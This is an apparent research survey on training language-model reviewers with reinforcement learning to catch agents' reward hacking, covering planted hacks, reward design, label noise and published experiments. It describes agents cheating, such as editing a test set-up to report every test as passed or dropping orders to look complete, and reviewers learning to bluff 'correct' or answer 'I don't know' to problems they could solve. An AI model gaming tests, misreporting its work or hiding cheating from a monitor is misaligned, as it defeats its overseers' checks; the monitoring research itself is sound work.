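The choice of clean transcripts greatly affects what these scores mean. Every hack in the dataset came from an agent that had an instruction to hack, so a detector could look for traces of the instruction instead of the hack. Belenky and colleagues made that harder by adding clean examples from agents that had the same instruction but didn't earn a reward by hacking. Their test set had 223 hacks, 248 instructed clean runs, and 219 runs with no such instruction. A detector that recognised the instruction perfectly but couldn't recognise hacking would have an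 AUROC of (219 + 0.5 × 248) / 467, or 0.73. Without the 248 instructed clean runs, it would score 1. The figures from Bercovich and colleagues use only clean runs without the instruction, so traces of it may have helped GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 gave the instructed but clean runs a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for the other clean runs. Belenky and colleagues excluded the instructed but clean runs when they scored GPT-5.4, because they thought it was right to flag talk of an adversarial assignment. A reviewer that judges what agents do would have to clear the instructed runs that solved the task honestly. However, about half of the instructed but clean runs earned no reward, and some may be failed hacks mislabelled as clean.

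### Different models and tasks

Using refusals as clean examples can introduce another clue, the style of the model that produced them. In Terminal Wrench, agents told to hack solved the task legitimately in 1,216 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 84% of those runs but only 31% of the hacks. A reviewer trained on just these two groups could do well by treating Claude's style as a sign of honesty. Storf and colleagues avoided this in their test set by using equal numbers of transcripts from three agent models.

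Differences between tasks can mislead a reviewer in the same way. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on six datasets and reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new examples from those datasets. When they left one dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUROC averaged 0.895, only slightly above the untrained model's 0.859. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliar kinds of hack, but a detector can also learn a dataset's templates and labelling habits. Comparing hacked and clean runs of the same task is a useful check. Belenky and colleagues did this for their commands-only detector and got the same AUROC as across all tasks, so it hadn't just learned which tasks tend to produce hacks.

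### Pairs that differ only in the plant

Matched pairs are the most direct way to control for task and model. Yang and colleagues matched each of their 1,505 misbehaving test answers with a benign answer to the same request, and Zheng and colleagues matched exploit runs with honest runs of the same task. But two separate runs of a task can still differ in hundreds of commands.

The original run is a closer match for an edited transcript. Both have the same task, agent and surrounding commands, but only one has been edited by the injector, which could give the plant away. To fix this, the injector can make a harmless edit to the original too, preferably in the same file and at the same point. For the date parser, it could change the test set-up to also print how long each test takes.

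| Command | Original run | Planted hack | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Edit the test set-up | – | Report every test as passed | Show each test's running time |
| 5. List the files changed so far | parser | parser, test set-up | parser, test set-up |
| 7. Run the tests and save the report | 7 passed, 3 failed | 10 passed | 7 passed, 3 failed, with times |
| Correct verdict | Clean | Misbehaviour at command 4 | Clean |

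The injector has now written a command and changed later outputs in both edited versions, so the reviewer can't tell them apart by the injector's style or by whether the agent touched the test set-up, and has to work out what the edit does. If the original agent cheated without anyone noticing, all three versions contain that misbehaviour and two have the wrong label. METR estimates that about 6% of its presumed-clean transcripts are mislabelled, so it makes sense to check the originals first.

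Having one model write both kinds of transcript helps only if its instructions don't create a new difference between them. For TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to use file paths relative to the project folder in clean transcripts, but their prompt for hacked transcripts had no such rule. Unless their later anonymisation removed the difference, a detector could learn to treat full file paths as a sign of cheating. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a safeguard. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 642 pairs of short reasoning transcripts, and a filter rejected any that leaked the writing instructions. The researchers used the pairs to train probes, which read a model's internal activity, so the method still needs testing on transcript reviewers.

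| Clue | Counter-measure | Published use |
|---|---|---|
| Injector's style | Harmless edits by the same injector | Follows from the reasoning. The nearest example is METR's use of one editor on the reasoning in all its transcripts |
| Outputs that do not fit | Execute the edited run | Tried in *When Actions Go Off-Task* |
| Talk of cheating | Remove reasoning from all transcripts | Tried by Storf and colleagues |
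| Different tasks | Match misbehaving and clean examples by task | Tried by Yang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues |
| Different agent models | Use an equal mix of models | Tried by Storf and colleagues |
| Clues that nobody anticipated | Hide the plant and see whether accuracy falls to chance | Follows from the reasoning. Belenky and colleagues ran a related test |

### Hiding the plant

To check the date-parser pair for remaining clues, a program could replace command 4 with the same placeholder in both edited versions. It would also have to hide the outputs of commands 5, 7 and 8 and the agent's closing message, because a reviewer who saw a report of ten passes next to an error on a leap day could legitimately infer that something was wrong. The placeholders must be in the same places in both versions, or their positions would become a clue.

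A reviewer that has to pick the planted version from each pair should be right half the time when all the evidence is hidden. Over 200 pairs, guessing would produce between 86 and 114 correct answers about 95% of the time. A score of 150 would mean that something other than the evidence gives the plants away. The developer should also train a simple classifier on the versions with the evidence hidden, because it may learn clues that an existing reviewer ignores.

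In a related test, Belenky and colleagues removed the actions that most affected their detector's score, then had GPT-5.4 judge the transcripts again. Removing five actions lowered GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.951 to 0.928, and removing five random actions had the same effect. Much of the real evidence probably remained, because Terminal Wrench doesn't mark which commands make up each hack, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 relied on irrelevant clues. A developer who had planted the hack would know exactly which commands to remove for this test.

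### Showing clean transcripts alongside

Deshpande and colleagues found that clean examples also help a reviewer while it is judging. They gave six models TRACE transcripts one at a time or in groups of five or ten, and varied the clean share of a group from 25% to 90%. As the clean share rose, every model's explanations matched the labels better. Models also did considerably better with groups of five than with single transcripts, while groups of ten added less. Claude Opus 4.5 had missed most hacks when it read transcripts one at a time, and it gained the most from groups of ten (34 percentage points).

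The instructions may account for some of this, because the reviewer was told to find "outliers", and hacked transcripts are outliers only when most of the group is clean. The experiment also involved no training, so it can't show whether a reviewer learns better from a larger share of clean examples. A reviewer who sees only a single run may have nothing to compare it with.

### Borderline cases

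The clean transcripts that are easiest to collect probably teach a reviewer the least. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from mainstream safety monitors were about safe transcripts, partly because the monitors also flag borderline cases. It suggests collecting verified safe examples from routine runs that trigger no alarm. These examples suit the paper's purpose of sorting alarms, but a monitor already judges them correctly. A transcript that triggered an alarm and that a person then confirmed was safe is more useful for training, because it shows the reviewer a mistake that reviewers make.

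Honest failure is one such case, and the agent's report can mislead a reviewer. In Kezendirane's scripted runs, the honest agent that made errors in three orders overstated its accuracy in its report. The agent that cheated by removing orders from its list could truthfully say that every order on it was complete. A reviewer that only checked the reports for false claims would flag the honest agent and clear the one that cheated.

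*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tells its labelling model to count a general solution as honest even if it is slow, approximate or wrong. The tests in its tasks are wrong, so every honest submission fails, and an agent may keep resubmitting honest work until it reaches the limit of ten submissions. Such transcripts could teach a reviewer that repeated failure isn't evidence of cheating. The labels need adjusting first, because they count a run as honest if the agent hacked but removed the hack before its final honest submission, and as not honest if the agent never hacked but ran out of messages before submitting anything. A reviewer that looks for attempts to hack should flag the first run and clear the second.

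Authorised actions can look suspicious because of the words involved. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on transcript compression unrelated to the dataset of the same name, found that false alarms came mostly from treating security terms such as "disarm" and "webshell" as violations. It recommends checking what the user authorised and whether the action only reads data or changes it. A developer could teach a reviewer to do this with paired scenarios like those of Lee and colleagues, in which the same action breaks a rule in one version and is allowed in the other.

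## Turning a known plant into a reward

In the date-parser example, the label is "misbehaviour at command 4", and the reviewer never sees it during training. The reviewer's answer is scored against the label, and what it learns depends on how much reward each part of the answer gets. Badly chosen rewards can teach it to flag everything or nothing.

### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

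1. The software picks a transcript, planted or clean, and hides the label.
2. The reviewer writes several reviews of it, say eight. They differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.
3. A program compares each review with the label and gives it a reward.
4. The training algorithm makes reviews that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The usual algorithm for the last step is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. If the G reviews of one transcript earn rewards r₁ to r_G, review i gets the advantage

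Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose three of the eight reviews flag the date-parser transcript and earn 1, while the other five pass it and earn 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each flag gets an advantage of +1.29 and each pass gets −0.77. Training then raises the probability of every word in the three flagging reviews and lowers it for the other five. The algorithm limits how far one update can move the model, and the original version adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

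Every word in a review gets the same advantage. If a review reasons well for a page and then gives the wrong command number, training discourages the whole page. Rewards are compared only among the eight reviews of the same transcript, so a bonus that all eight earn has no effect, and a group with identical rewards contributes nothing to training.

### Paying for the verdict

The simplest reward depends only on the verdict. The reviewer gets 1 for a correct flag and 0 for a missed plant. On a clean transcript, it gets *a* for a pass and −*c* for a false alarm.

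Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a probability q that the transcript contains misbehaviour. Flagging it earns q − c(1 − q) on average, and passing it earns a(1 − q). Flagging is therefore the better choice when

q > (a + c) / (1 + a + c)

| Reward for a correct pass (a) | Cost of a false alarm (c) | Flag when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% |
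| 1 | 8 | 90% |

If a and c are both zero, flagging never lowers the reviewer's reward, so the reviewer does best by flagging every transcript. Otherwise only their sum matters, because a + c is the difference in reward between the right and the wrong answer on a clean transcript.

GRPO undoes this choice by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. When three of eight reviews flag a clean transcript, the passes get an advantage of +0.77 and the flags get −1.29 if a is 1 and c is 0. If c is 8, the rewards are 1 and −8, but the advantages are the same because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap. With a verdict-only reward, the threshold therefore stays at 50% regardless of the penalty for a false alarm.

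Leaving out the division restores the intended threshold. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this variant and its drawback, that it gives less weight to problems the model almost always gets wrong. For a reviewer, those problems would include the best-hidden plants.

A verdict-only reward also encourages guessing when one answer is much more common. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge whether competition programs were correct. In one test run, they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, and 85% of the training programs were faulty. The training reward rose, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model also investigated less, with its average number of tool calls per program (such as trying the code on an input) falling from 4.9 to below one.

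Changing a penalty mostly trades one kind of error for another. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the model accepted a faulty program. On hard problems, 81.0% of the programs it accepted were correct, up from 77.8%, but it accepted only 62.9% of the correct programs, down from 76.7%. They trained the final model without the penalty.

### Paying for the right commands

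Rewarding only the verdict gives the reviewer little incentive to locate the misbehaviour. To reward localisation as well, the program can compare the command numbers in the review with those in the label and use the F1 score, which HackBench uses for testing. These are the rewards for the date parser, where only command 4 is a plant.

| Commands named | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
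| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| All eight | 0.125 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward were recall alone, the reviewer would get full marks for naming all eight commands. Rewarding only precision would encourage it to name just the command it is surest of, even if the plant had five. With F1, naming one of the five would score 0.33.

F1 gives no credit for a near miss, so early in training a reviewer may rarely earn any reward on a long transcript. *AgenTracer*, the model that looks for the step that made a run fail, was trained with a reward that gives partial credit for near misses. Half of the reward depends on naming the right agent in a team of agents. The other half is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance in steps from the right answer. An answer one step away earns 61% of that half, two steps away 14%, and three steps away about 1%. An answer in the wrong format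 earns nothing.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter model located 21% of steps exactly on a hand-made test, up from 3%, and 37% on an automatically built one, up from 6%. Nobody trained a version without the partial credit, so its contribution is unknown. Partial credit also has a drawback when the target is misbehaviour. In the date-parser transcript, it would reward a reviewer for naming command 5, which only lists files, and give almost no reward for naming command 7, which shows the false report.

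Adding localisation also changes how confident the reviewer should be that a transcript is bad before flagging it. Suppose a flag on a planted transcript earns 0.4 plus 0.6 × F1, and passing a clean transcript earns 1. If the reviewer usually reaches an F1 of 0.5, a correct flag earns 0.7 on average and the threshold rises from 50% to 1/1.7, or 59%. If it reaches only 0.1 on very long transcripts, the threshold is 68%. The reviewer would then pass some transcripts that it thinks are probably bad, because it can't find the command. A developer can prevent this by lowering the reward for a correct pass to match the average reward for a correct flag.

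### Paying for honest confidence

A developer with limited time to read flagged transcripts needs to know how sure the reviewer is. The Brier score penalises the reviewer by (q − y)², where q is its stated probability of misbehaviour and y is 1 if the transcript contains misbehaviour and 0 if it is clean.

A reviewer minimises its expected penalty by reporting its real belief. If the true chance of misbehaviour is 70%, a reviewer that reports 70% receives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The average penalty is 0.30 for reporting 100% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

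*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines this penalty with a reward for being right. The model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is correct, and it receives a reward of z − (q − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At full confidence, the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the model has a chance p of being right and reports q = p, its average reward is p², and any other q gives less. The model therefore does best on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that likelihood as its confidence.

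The logarithmic score, another common way to reward honest probabilities, would break this. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model could avoid the penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence. A reviewer asked to locate a plant could do this by naming an obviously innocent command. It would earn about 0, whereas an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would lose 0.19 on average. The honest answer would score higher only if its chance of being right were above about 65%. With the Brier score, the innocent command also earns 0, but any honest attempt earns more on average.

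### Correcting for rarity

A reviewer whose confidence is accurate during training will be much too confident on real transcripts. Suppose half the training transcripts contain planted misbehaviour, and nine in ten of those the reviewer rates at 90% are bad. Evidence of that strength must then be nine times as common in bad transcripts as in clean ones, appearing, for example, in 9% of bad transcripts and 1% of clean ones.

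Now suppose 100 of 10,000 real transcripts are bad. The same evidence appears in 9 of the bad transcripts and 99 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 9 of those 108 are bad, so the reviewer's confidence should drop from 90% to about 8%.

The general rule uses odds, the probability of misbehaviour divided by the probability of none. If half the training transcripts contained plants, the actual odds are the reviewer's stated odds multiplied by the odds that a real transcript contains misbehaviour. If the reviewer is 90% confident and one real transcript in 100 contains misbehaviour, the actual odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11.

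| Confidence after half-planted training | If 1 in 10 is bad | If 1 in 100 is bad | If 1 in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

It is easier to train on a balanced mix with a Brier score and correct the reviewer's confidence afterwards than to build the correction into the verdict reward. If one transcript in 100 is bad and the reviewer should flag only those more likely bad than not, the threshold on the training mix has to be 99%, so a + c has to be 99. One false alarm would then outweigh 99 correct flags, and a few unlucky batches could teach the reviewer never to flag.

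The correction deals only with how common misbehaviour is. It assumes that natural misbehaviour leaves the same kind of evidence as the plants, and that everyday clean transcripts look like the clean ones in training. The developer also needs an estimate of how often agents misbehave, which is hard to get.

### Paying for evidence that checks out

None of these rewards depends on the reviewer's explanation, which can be false even when the verdict and the command are right, as Kezendirane's experiment showed.

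The easiest remedy is to check quotations. The reviewer has to copy the text it relies on, and a program confirms that the text appears at the cited command. This rules out invented evidence, but a real quotation can still be used to support a false explanation. A stronger check is a test that the program can run, such as giving the parser a date that it still gets wrong.

Deng and colleagues based most of their reward on such a test. Their model reads a problem and a program and can experiment in a sandbox. If it rejects the program, it has to write a short script that prints an input on which the program fails.

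| What the model achieves on a faulty program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects it | 0.05 |
| Supplies a script that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces an input that the problem's rules allow | 0.10 |
| The program fails on that input | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

The small payments help the model to learn the early steps before it can find real failures. Accepting a correct program earns 1.

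The training used 20,000 programs written by AI models. The share of faulty programs that the model could break rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. On a new set of 900 programs from the 2026 USACO contests, a US programming competition, its verdict accuracy rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. The verdict-only run had produced no such improvement.

The reward did not depend on whether the written explanation was correct, because no program can check that. Three competitive programmers therefore audited 400 explanations. When the program could run and the model had supplied an input, that input broke the program for 71.6% of the correct explanations and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. An input that breaks the program is a useful proxy for a correct explanation, at least for code.

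Some misbehaviour has no test of this kind. For selective reporting, the reviewer can cite the results the agent left out, and for a broken rule, the evidence has to include the rule. No test shows that a transcript is clean, either. Deng and colleagues could require evidence for a rejection but not for an acceptance, and this imbalance can ruin training if the reviewer gets reward for unchecked acceptances.

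### When one verdict goes unchecked

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, made the closest controlled study of this problem. They used a program to change one thing in each of a set of short Python functions from MBPP, a public set of programming exercises. For example, it might turn "n − 1" into "n − 2". They kept a changed function only if it failed a hidden test that the original passed. This use of mutation testing to make training data produced 7,358 buggy versions. Half the training examples were buggy and half were correct.

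A model read each function and answered "correct" or "buggy". If it answered "buggy", it also had to give a counterexample, a call to the function that returns a wrong result. The software ran this call on both the original function and the one under review. The model received a reward of r if the original worked and the reviewed function failed or gave a different result. It received a reward of b for answering "correct", which the software didn't check, even when the function was buggy. Any other answer received no reward.

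Bottman and Oblomkov knew which functions were buggy and could have checked a verdict of "correct" by running the hidden tests. They left out this check to imitate bugs that tests miss.

On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for a counterexample earns r with probability p, the model's success rate, or p·r on average. In a group of n answers with k attempts and n − k bluffs, the expected advantage of an attempt is (n − k)/n × (p·r − b), leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation as they did. Training should therefore favour honest attempts when

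p·r/b > 1

For one of their models p was 0.735 and b was 0.3, so a working counterexample had to earn more than 0.41.

This comparison leaves out the correct functions, on which "correct" is the right answer. Rewarding it there makes the model more inclined to say it everywhere, including about buggy code. The refined condition is

p̃·r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards buggy functions on which the model still gives both answers. The term κ measures the pull from the correct functions, and in this experiment it equals s × W_correct/W_buggy. Each W is the sum of h(1 − h) over one kind of function, where h is the chance that the model says "buggy", so functions on which the model is undecided count most. The factor s measures how far training on correct functions shifts the verdict on buggy ones, compared with training on other buggy ones. At the start of training, κ was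 close to 1 for both models. It shrinks as the model settles on its answers for the correct functions.

The results for the two models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and Microsoft's slightly larger Phi-3.5-mini, largely fit the theory.

| p·r/b | Qwen: buggy code called buggy | Qwen: correct code called correct | Phi: buggy code called buggy | Phi: correct code called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
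| Before this training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At ratios below 1, both models ended up calling nearly every function correct. At 1.25, which is between 1 and 1 + κ, they first stopped reporting almost all bugs and then partly recovered. At 3, they found most bugs but also called about half of the correct functions buggy, because the push towards "buggy" had spilled over to them. Bottman and Oblomkov had measured this spillover before training and predicted that it would dominate at a ratio of about 2.2. A developer who keeps raising the reward for proven flags in response to missed misbehaviour may therefore get a reviewer that wrongly flags half of the agents that did nothing wrong.

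Removing the correct functions from the reviewer's training was even worse. After 30 steps on buggy functions only, with a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model called every buggy function buggy, but the share of correct functions it called correct fell from 80% to zero.

The title refers to a "race" because p can rise during training. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this mainly on logic puzzles, which ask a model whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They compared the normal reward with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate. At a ratio of 0.95, honest verdicts became rarer in all four runs with the normal reward, but the remaining attempts got better, and honesty recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four lottery runs, honesty ended at 1% or less. A reward that starts slightly too low can therefore still restore honesty if it depends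 on a real check and the model improves before it stops trying.

This suggests rewarding checked evidence generously at first and cutting the reward once p has risen. On harder puzzles, three runs that followed this schedule stayed at least 67% honest at the final reward. At that same reward, three runs without the schedule fell to between 4% and 15% honest before partly recovering.

The models that collapsed kept the ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activity before training and not updated afterwards, still separated them with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. So a reviewer that passes everything may still contain the information needed to do better.

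The same arithmetic applies to a third answer such as "unclear", which a developer might add for disputed transcripts. In a test on school mathematics, a model earned 1 for a right answer, earned 0 for "I don't know", and lost points for a wrong answer. It solved about 70% of the problems it tried, which put the break-even penalty at 2.34. When the penalty was four times that, the model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight earlier tries.

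The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, the functions were only a few lines long, and Bottman and Oblomkov ran each code setting only once. The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to a large reviewer reading hundreds of commands, but the sign of p·r − b should still matter wherever training rewards one verdict without checking it.

### What a complete label changes

Planted transcripts avoid the problem if the labels are complete. The developer knows that command 4 is a plant, so a review that passes the transcript gets a reward of 0 and the reviewer gains nothing by bluffing. A reviewer should then pass a planted transcript only when its estimate of q is below the flagging threshold.

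When transcripts are only presumed clean, the reviewer's verdict on them is again unchecked. If the original agent cheated and nobody noticed, a wrong pass earns the reward *a* and a correct flag incurs the penalty *c*. At METR's estimated error rate of 6%, the reviewer would be rewarded for overlooking misbehaviour in around 60 of 1,000 presumed-clean transcripts.

To let evidence override a wrong label, Deng and colleagues give the model a bonus of 0.10 for finding a valid failing input for a program that the official tests accepted. Proof then brings a higher reward than agreeing with the label, but only if the model succeeds in finding it. If the reward is 1.1 for a proven flag, 0 for a failed attempt and 1 for a pass, looking for proof is worthwhile only with a success rate above 91%. A larger bonus would lower that threshold, but Bottman and Oblomkov's result at a ratio of 3 is a reason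 for caution. Checking the clean transcripts before training avoids this trade-off.

### Learning to see bugs in correct code

Models can also learn to find nonexistent faults when every training example contains a real one. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that repair programs, using GRPO on 5,274 programs with one synthetic bug each. The usual reward was 1 if the repaired program passed its tests, and it did not discourage unnecessary changes.

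They then gave the models 1,512 correct programs and asked for a fix. The right response was to change nothing.

| Model | Correct programs left alone before training | After training on test results only | After *PreciseCoder* training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

Asking for a fix implies that something is broken, so these figures probably overstate how often the models would detect bugs unprompted. But the request was the same before and after training, and training on test results made all three models worse.

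Zhan and colleagues' remedy was to make a third of the reward depend on an F1 score for the edits, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the bugs that the model fixed. To check whether a bug is fixed, the software takes the known correct repair, replaces the part that fixes that bug with the model's version, and runs the tests. Precision is the share of the edited lines that were necessary for the fix. After training on test results only, the smallest model edited an average of 13.8 lines per task. With the new reward, it edited 3.0 and solved as many tasks.

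The models became better at leaving correct programs unchanged, even though their training included no correct programs. Rewarding a transcript reviewer for naming exactly the right commands might reduce false alarms in the same way. Training would still need clean transcripts, because even the improved models changed about half of the correct programs.

Adding rewards together can give a less important one too much weight. If all eight reviews of a transcript give the same verdict, only localisation differs between them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes even a small difference count as much as a large one. Zhan and colleagues guard against this by standardising the test result and the F1 score separately before combining them, so that the less important part can't outweigh a correct repair.

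### Two small demonstrations

Two hackathon projects from 2026 apply the whole method on a small scale. *HackWatch*, by Afras, has 30 coding tasks and 12 types of hack. For each example, the software plants a hack or leaves the work honest, and a scripted worker produces the code changes. A small reviewer, Qwen2.5-1.5B, sees the task and the changes, answers "allow", "flag" or "block", and gives its confidence. GRPO then trains it against the hidden label.

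A correct verdict earns 0.85, plus up to 0.15 for confidence and up to 0.15 for catching a hack early. The formula subtracts up to 0.5 for a confident mistake and 0.1 for blocking honest work, then limits the total to between 0 and 1. As written, that limit cancels both penalties, because a wrong verdict earns 0 before any penalty and the limit raises negative totals back to 0. The best policy is therefore to claim full confidence every time, which is what Afras introduced the penalty for confident mistakes to prevent.

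Afras's write-up reports an F1 of 0.970 and no false alarms on 150 examples, but it attributes these results to a "heuristic scorer" and doesn't show that the trained model produced them. The project's code page, Afras99's *HackWatch*, gives the same figures without mentioning the scorer. The term "heuristic scorer" suggests a set of fixed rules. If so, simple rules can spot these plants, which would make the plants poor training material. The breakdown by type also leaves out the four "stealth" hacks, which Afras designed to avoid recognisable patterns. *HackWatch* is therefore a useful illustration of the loop, but it doesn't show that the loop works.

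*The Snitch* reports scores for a model trained to review research agents' recorded tool use for reward hacking, laziness and deception. The reward is based on the classification, with a bonus for citing the decisive evidence. The test has 120 examples that the model didn't train on, and random guessing gets about 25% of them right.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 0.975 |
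| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0% | 0.900 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after 400 training steps | 75.8% | 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.8% | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with three examples in its instructions | 56.7% | 0.438 |

The small model gained 19 points and overtook an untrained model several times its size, though it stayed well behind GPT-4o, which was an old model by 2026. Its accuracy was lower than Llama's, but it earned as much reward, which suggests it had learned to collect the evidence bonus.

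None of the four larger models earned that bonus on any of the 275 misbehaving examples they classified correctly. The project presents this as a gap in their abilities, but four scores of exactly zero more likely mean that the check requires a particular citation format, which the small model could learn in training. If so, some of the small model's extra reward came from learning the format, and a developer should test an evidence check on good human-written citations before training on it.

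### The nearest larger runs

No larger published run appears to combine planted misbehaviour in agents' transcripts, a reward computed from the hidden label, and a language model reviewer trained by reinforcement learning.

| Work | What the model judges | Where the known answers come from | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Competition programs | Official tests of programs with natural errors | Plants, transcripts and misbehaviour |
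| *AgenTracer* | Failed runs by teams of agents | Injected faults and corrected failures | Misbehaviour and clean runs |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Short functions | Automatic changes to correct code | Transcripts and misbehaviour |

*AgentWatcher* (2026) uses GRPO to train a monitor for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The monitor looks for an outsider's attack rather than the agent's own misbehaviour. Training with a reward of 1 or 0 for correct detection helped the monitor catch slightly more attacks on some datasets but made the agent slightly worse at its ordinary work on one. Scoring the wording of the monitor's output against a reference gave the better balance overall.

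Deng and colleagues' run is the best evidence that this kind of reward can train a capable reviewer, because it used a fairly large model and thousands of examples. But competition programs are short, and one failing input is enough to prove a program wrong. An agent's transcript can be a million characters long and contain only one bad command, and nobody has yet published whether the same reward works on transcripts like that.

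## Wrong labels and plants that are too easy or too hard

Because the reward is computed from hidden labels, a wrong label trains the reviewer towards the wrong verdict. If a plant is so obvious or so well hidden that all eight reviews of a transcript earn the same reward, the reviewer learns nothing from that transcript.

### What a wrong label does

A transcript labelled clean may contain misbehaviour that nobody noticed. METR expects this of about 6% of its presumed-clean transcripts. The opposite error can happen when the injector writes a harmless command and the transcript is labelled as misbehaviour anyway. A failed attempt to cheat should still be labelled as misbehaviour, but a command that only changes the layout of a test report should not, even if the injector was supposed to write misbehaviour.

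Suppose a fraction e of the labels is wrong, at random, and a review gets a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label. The average reward is then 1 − e for a correct verdict and e for an incorrect one, a gap of 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, the gap is 0.8, and the reviewer needs roughly a quarter more training to make the same progress. With 50% wrong, the gap is zero.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that with a faulty checker, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers is 1 minus the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. A maths checker that rejects 10% of right answers but never accepts a wrong one leaves a gap of 0.9. A wrong transcript label shrinks the gap by twice as much because there are only two verdicts, and denying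 the reward to one means giving it to the other.

Wrong labels do less harm to localisation. If a label marks the wrong command out of 264, a review that names the right one gets no credit, but very few mistaken reviews will name the same wrong command, so the gap is close to 1 − e.

Label errors do much more damage when they are concentrated in one kind of misbehaviour. Suppose a training set has 500 correctly labelled planted transcripts and 500 presumed-clean ones, 30 of which contain unnoticed misbehaviour. In every row of this table, 3% of all labels are wrong.

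| The 30 unnoticed cases | Plants of the same kind | Share of that kind labelled clean | Reward gap for that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three each of ten kinds | 50 of each | 6% | 0.89 |
| All of one kind | 50 | 38% | 0.25 |
| All of one kind | None | 100% | −1 |

In the last row the gap is negative, so the reviewer learns to overlook that kind of misbehaviour. To keep the gap above zero, the developer needs more plants of each kind than there are unnoticed cases of it. This works only if the reviewer can't tell plants from natural cases. If it can, it will earn full reward by flagging the plants and passing the natural cases.

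Harmless plants have the opposite effect. If the injector often labels innocent edits to a test set-up file as misbehaviour, the reviewer learns to flag agents for editing that file.

### Random errors mostly slow training

The evidence on faulty rewards comes from models trained to solve problems, mainly in maths and programming, rather than to review transcripts. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of reward errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They found audits of the checkers used for agents' work, but no study that trained a model with those checkers.

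The table gives some of the results they collected. "Reversed" means that right answers earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1.

| Error in the reward | Task | Score with the error | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed on 40% of questions, chosen at random | Maths | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| Random, mostly rejecting right answers, with a gap of 0.3 | Programming | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| Random, mostly accepting wrong answers, with a gap of 0.3 | Programming | 14.6% | 20.8% |
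| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Arithmetic | 64.3% | 85.6% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Arithmetic | 0.6% | 85.6% |

In the first result, a gap of only 0.2 was enough for Qwen2.5-7B to climb from 4.8% to 72.0%. This result is also the closest to a reviewer's situation, because a wrong transcript label affects all eight reviews of that transcript. In programming experiments, the best score stayed within 2 points of the error-free run when rewards were reversed for whole groups of attempts at up to 15% of problems. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

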